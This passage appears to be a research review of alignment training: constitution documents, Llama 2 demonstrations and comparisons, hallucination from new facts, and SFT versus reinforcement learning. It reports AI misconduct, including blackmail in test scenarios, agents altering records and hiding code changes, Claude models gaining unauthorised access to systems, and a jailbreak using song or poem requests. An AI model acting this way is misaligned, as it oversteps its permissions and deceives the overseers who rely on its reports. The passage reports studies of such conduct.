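Studies outside Anthropic are less encouraging. Baines and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear when the model learned to reason. In their main experiment, they trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest. When the fairest crew later cost more, the model chose the charter's crew 90 percent of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the demonstrations (2 percent) so that the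 assistant chose the cheaper crew against the charter, that figure fell to 13 percent.

The two versions discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues had been reassured by a correlation between their models' knowledge of the constitution and lower rates of blackmail. The charter experiment shows that a model's behaviour can stop matching its knowledge after a little contrary training. Most of the experiment's results come from a single training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they copied.

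De la Fuente and Conmy examined two models released with *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in which Anthropic researchers trained models on the content of their specification before fine-tuning them. One had trained on documents and then demonstrations, the other on demonstrations only. Both then trained on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point the demonstrations-only model had lost 88 percent of its improvement in conduct, and the other had lost 39 percent. This too was a single run, but it suggests that training on documents helps preserve good behaviour through later training, though it doesn't guarantee it.

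### Beyond the three scenarios

Kutasov and colleagues say their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning. For example, they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also can't fully explain why the methods work. They worked mostly with mid-sized and small Claude models, and other companies' models may respond differently. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with these methods among others, scored 0 percent on the misconduct tests, but the researchers say their audits can't rule out situations in which it would do serious harm.

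The published scenarios are also becoming less useful as tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage 48 times across several companies' models and saw no harmful action. It concludes that a real test now needs harder, less public scenarios. These runs do not replicate the advice experiment, because the models had not been trained on that dataset for comparison. To attempt a replication, an outside group would need access to Claude Sonnet 4's weights or a comparable model.

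In a follow-up to the 2025 study, Anthropic described new problems in simulated jobs, where AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human go-between. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports real incidents too. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems three times during security evaluations, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate government test. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The difficult-advice dataset was meant to correct a fault similar to the second.

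Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had noticed a small case of this. After training on the constitution, their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". High-quality demonstrations did not remove the difference, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

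## Llama 2: the limits on what people can demonstrate

Claude wrote almost all of Anthropic's advice dataset. Three years earlier, Meta paid people to write demonstrations for Llama 2-Chat, the assistant built on its open model Llama 2, and stopped once the model wrote roughly as well as they did. Meta's report on the project, *Llama 2* (2023), argues that a model trained to imitate people can't write better than the best of them, but that people can still judge answers they couldn't write themselves.

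### 27,540 demonstrations, then 1.4 million comparisons

The researchers started with public instruction-tuning data but found that much of it lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of those examples and had annotators from outside vendors write new ones, which noticeably improved the model. The choice of vendor markedly affected the resulting model, so the researchers still had to check the annotators' work.

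Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. Its researchers compared the annotators' writing with the SFT model's samples on 180 examples and were surprised to find that the samples were often just as good. They don't report how often, and 180 is a small sample, but the result persuaded them to move effort to comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different versions of the model, and picked the better one. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these choices, about 51 for every demonstration.

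### Whether the best writers set a ceiling

Even good annotators write answers of uneven quality, and SFT teaches a model to imitate the worst ones too. Meta's researchers argue that people are more consistent when they compare two answers, so a reward model soon learns to give the worst answers low scores.

A model that imitated its annotators perfectly would write like one picked at random, so its typical answer would match the average writer's rather than the best writers'. But it can be more accurate than the writers if it always gives its most probable answer. Suppose that on every factual question 80 percent of the writers are right and the others all make different mistakes. The model will then be right every time, although each writer is right only 80 percent of the time. This works for facts and arithmetic, where there is one right answer and the mistakes vary, but much less well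 for essays.

The limit applies to people's writing, not to SFT itself. Until the fourth of five RLHF versions, Meta used only best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model was fine-tuned on the answers of its own that a reward model scored highest, so it was still learning by imitation.

How much it helps to pick the best of several answers depends on the judge. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. A judge whose scores also follow a bell curve, but which puts only 63 percent of pairs in the right order, would pick answers about 0.57 standard deviations above the mean. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched annotators' choices in 63 percent of comparisons. The figure was 81 percent when annotators had found one answer significantly better, and 55 percent when they had seen hardly any difference. Judging is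 therefore limited too, because comparisons become less informative once all of a model's answers are good.

Meta's experience can't show how much comparisons are worth for the same effort, since they outnumbered the demonstrations so heavily.

### What an expert's answer costs

Companies seldom publish what they pay for expert-written answers, so most totals are estimates, and these can be very inaccurate. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a commentary on Meta's report, corrected its cost estimate for the comparisons by a factor of two because it had counted prompts instead of comparisons.

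Suppose, for a rough estimate, that an expert charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour to write an answer or three minutes to compare two. A thousand answers would cost $50,000. Meta's 27,540 would cost about $1.4 million and take one person seven working years. Each comparison would cost a tenth as much as an answer, but 1.4 million of them would still cost about $7 million. Crowd workers are much cheaper. Dubois and colleagues paid them about 30 cents per comparison for *AlpacaFarm*.

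Volunteers are another source. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, produced by more than 13,500 volunteers. The messages include the user's side of each conversation. Models trained on the collection consistently beat their base models on standard benchmarks. Volunteers can cover many languages and everyday subjects, but a project that needs several hundred answers from heart surgeons can't count on enough of them volunteering.

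### Backflips, and tasks that nobody can judge

People can easily recognise some behaviours that they cannot demonstrate. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. They used people's choices between pairs of short clips to teach simulated agents behaviours such as a backflip. For most tasks, between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough.

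*Preference Transformer* (2023) extended this to double backflips by a simulated one-legged robot, using 300 requests for human feedback. A reward model that considered only one moment at a time failed, because a single moment doesn't show how many times the robot has turned.

People can sometimes show the result they want without being able to perform each action. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) taught a simulated agent to backflip from one video and people's ratings, with 350 annotations in total. The video contained none of the motor commands. Similarly, someone may be able to write tests for a program without being able to write the program itself.

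People can judge a backflip in seconds, but a long research report may take them days, and they may still miss a false claim. The survey *Deep Research* lists distinguishing novelty from hallucination as an open problem in evaluating AI research agents. For such tasks, comparisons fail for the same reason as demonstrations, and a reward model trained on them may learn to reward whatever convinces the raters. Gudibande and colleagues found that style could convince raters even on ordinary questions.

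### Rare requests and long tasks

Meta's researchers describe safety as a problem of rare cases. If a dangerous kind of request occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 27,540 prompts has a 76 percent chance of containing no example of it, so someone has to think of it. Meta had more than 350 people try to provoke unsafe answers, and they found that asking early versions of the model for a song or a poem reliably got around refusals. The researchers used data from these sessions in later training, which helps with tricks that the testers thought of.

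Long tasks done with tools are also hard to cover with demonstrations, because the web contains many finished reports but few records of the searches, dead ends and revisions behind them. *Deep Research* describes early systems that learned to split a question into searches from hand-annotated examples or general rules, which often suited the final task poorly. Later systems rewarded the search planner only when the documents it found led to a correct answer, so nobody had to demonstrate a good plan.

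Mistakes also accumulate over a long task. A model that copies an expert correctly 98 percent of the time at each step has a 36 percent chance of completing 50 steps without an error. After an error, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers because no expert would have reached it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites an older finding that training on a learner's own attempts can work better than training on an expert's recorded demonstrations, even when the same expert supplies the guidance in both cases.

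### Facts the model does not know

An expert's demonstration can also state a fact that the model never learned in pretraining. SFT then trains the model to assert something it has no basis for, and researchers had long suspected that this teaches models to make things up.

Gekhman et al. (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They asked the model factual questions using ten different sets of worked examples, and sorted the facts by how often it answered correctly. A fact was "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was always correct and "maybe known" if it was sometimes correct. It was "weakly known" if only randomly sampled answers were ever correct, and "unknown" if no answers were. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on each kind of fact and tested them on other questions.

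| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, best stopping point (%) | Test accuracy, 50 epochs (%) | Accuracy on highly known facts, 50 epochs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known ones wrong. In mixed training sets, a simple formula fitted the results well:

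$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set that is known facts the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, accuracy is about 40.6 percent when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4 percent when it has learned both halves. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping after 5 to 10 epochs avoided most of the harm. Models are often trained on small curated sets for more epochs than that, as InstructGPT's SFT model and LIMA were.

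In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training reached 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy didn't fall.

New facts about invented names that resembled real ones did far more harm than new facts about random strings of characters. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A million facts about random strings caused almost no errors. This difference suggests that the model wasn't simply learning to bluff, because then any new fact should do the same damage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about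 similar things.

Their experiment measures only whether the model forgets facts it used to know. A model may also become more likely to invent answers to questions it can't answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar questions in their training data. Demonstrations that admit ignorance might therefore help, but the writer would need to know which questions the model can't answer.

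Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. The loss fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On 15,000 Alpaca examples, the same penalty cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7, and a judge model rated the answers no worse.

### Cards and street directions with new rules

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it can already produce, which avoids much of the knowledge mismatch. It may also teach skills that carry over better to new situations. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images. In one task, the model combined four playing cards to make 24, and in the other it followed directions through a city. They gave the model some SFT, then trained one copy with more SFT and another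 with reinforcement learning, using equal compute.

During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and the directions used compass points. In the test, the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the directions used left and right. The prompt stated the new rules. The table gives the percentage of card problems solved and of navigation steps taken correctly.

| Test with new rules | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
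| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT greatly hurt performance here, while reinforcement learning brought only small gains on the card game. Those gains depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. In a separate run with text cards, the gain was about half a point with one round of checking and six points with ten rounds.

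Reinforcement learning still needed SFT first. Without it, the base model rambled so much that every run failed. But with too much SFT, the model collapsed to the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not repair it.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training prompts caused much of this failure. The researchers used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. After ordinary SFT, a Qwen model failed completely at Sokoban when the prompt renamed the four moves. But when the researchers kept the new names in the prompt and scored the model's answers by the old ones, it succeeded 93 percent of the time. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it was ignoring the move names in the prompt, which had never changed in training.

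They then varied the rules in the training prompts and added worked reasoning to the demonstrations. These are the Qwen model's success rates in percent.

| Training | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, hardest puzzles | Cards, face cards as 11 to 13 | Cards, five instead of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on answers | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 84–92 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
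| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 97–100 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 55–76 | 10 | 80 | 22 |

Better demonstrations removed most of the weakness that Chu and colleagues found. But the reasoning in them came from another model that the researchers had first trained on the same games by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. The result shows what SFT can do with excellent demonstrations but leaves open whether people could have supplied them.

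The same is true of Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They point out that reinforcement learning usually learns from eight attempts at each problem, while SFT learns from one solution. When they trained with SFT on as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, it did as well as reinforcement learning on subjects outside mathematics. It did better still when 90 percent of the solutions came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced and 10 percent from a stronger model. With one solution per problem, the stronger model's solutions alone had worked worse than those of the model trained by reinforcement learning. Apparently a good demonstration has to suit the learner as well as be correct, and an outside expert can't easily make sure that it suits the learner.

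Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for small sets in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained a Qwen base model with 14 billion parameters on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one epoch it had improved little outside mathematics, but after eight its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 percent. With the same number of updates, 2,500 examples repeated eight times gave 59.9 percent, against 46.8 for 20,000 examples seen once. However, the training also made models less safe, as they would reason that a harmful request was for educational purposes and then comply.

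Results also vary between models. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary SFT on mathematics raised one model's average on other tests by 1.7 points and lowered another's by 6.2. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), software bugs explain some of the reported advantages of other methods over SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and that simple sequence worked best once the bugs were fixed.

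### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A model can also lose old skills while it learns a new one. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using SFT and reinforcement learning with dozens of settings for each. At equal performance on the new task, SFT substantially lowered scores on unrelated tests, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

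They found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the base model's. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D=\sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts *x*, where *y* runs over the possible answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers A and B are both correct, and that the base model gives A 60 percent of the time, B 20 percent and a wrong answer 20 percent. Reinforcement learning might cut the wrong answer to 2 percent and keep A three times as common as B, for a divergence of 0.30. If every demonstration happens to use B, SFT might produce 97 percent B, 1 percent A and 2 percent wrong answers. The new model is just as accurate, but the divergence is 2.60.

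In a small experiment on handwritten digits, the divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models it explained 71 percent. For the digits, the researchers could also calculate the ideal demonstrations, which gave perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence. Models trained by SFT on these forgot even less than models trained by reinforcement learning. Training a model only on correct answers it had just written also gave results much like those of full reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the model's own answers, which people writing from scratch can't easily do.

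Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence damages old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Their results are about old skills, so they don't settle the dispute about new rules.

### Fewer than ten examples from one person

The cost of demonstrations matters much less when the goal is to match one person's style. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten. It starts with brief SFT on the person's examples. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO pairs each one with the person's version, which it treats as better. It uses these preference pairs for DPO. Seven examples with ten model answers each would give 70 pairs. DITTO repeats this process as the model improves, and also treats answers from later versions of the model as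 better than those from earlier versions.

In one study, 16 people supplied the examples by editing emails drafted by GPT-4. DITTO's win rate was 12 points higher than SFT's and 28 points higher than that of prompts the participants wrote, though the headline figures don't show how ties were counted. The researchers also found that DITTO needed about a tenth as many examples as a method that asks people for comparisons.

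DITTO treats the person's version as always better than the model's. That is reasonable for someone's own emails, because the writer decides what counts as their style. It would have been a poor assumption for Meta, whose model often wrote as well as its annotators did.

### Checking what no person could have written

Models now write most demonstrations, which removes much of the cost and lets a small team cover subjects in which it has no expert. This helps less with rare situations, because someone still has to think of each kind of situation before requesting demonstrations of it. Demonstrations from a more knowledgeable model can also worsen the knowledge mismatch by including facts that the model being trained hasn't learned. Training a model on its own best answers avoids this, but only works for tasks it sometimes gets right.

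Somebody also has to decide which demonstrations are good. Programs can do this for mathematics with known answers or code with tests, even when no person could have written the solution, but not for medical advice or the judgement calls in a long research project. Meta's check of 180 examples worked because the researchers could read two answers and tell which was better. If a demonstration were beyond their own ability, they might be able to judge only its fluency.

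Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because its reward also comes from people, programs or other models. A judge model can read more than any person, but someone must first establish that its judgements are sound. People can check parts of an answer they couldn't have written, such as a calculation or a quotation. Such checks would not have caught the preference for owls that Cloud and colleagues' model passed to another model through lists of numbers.
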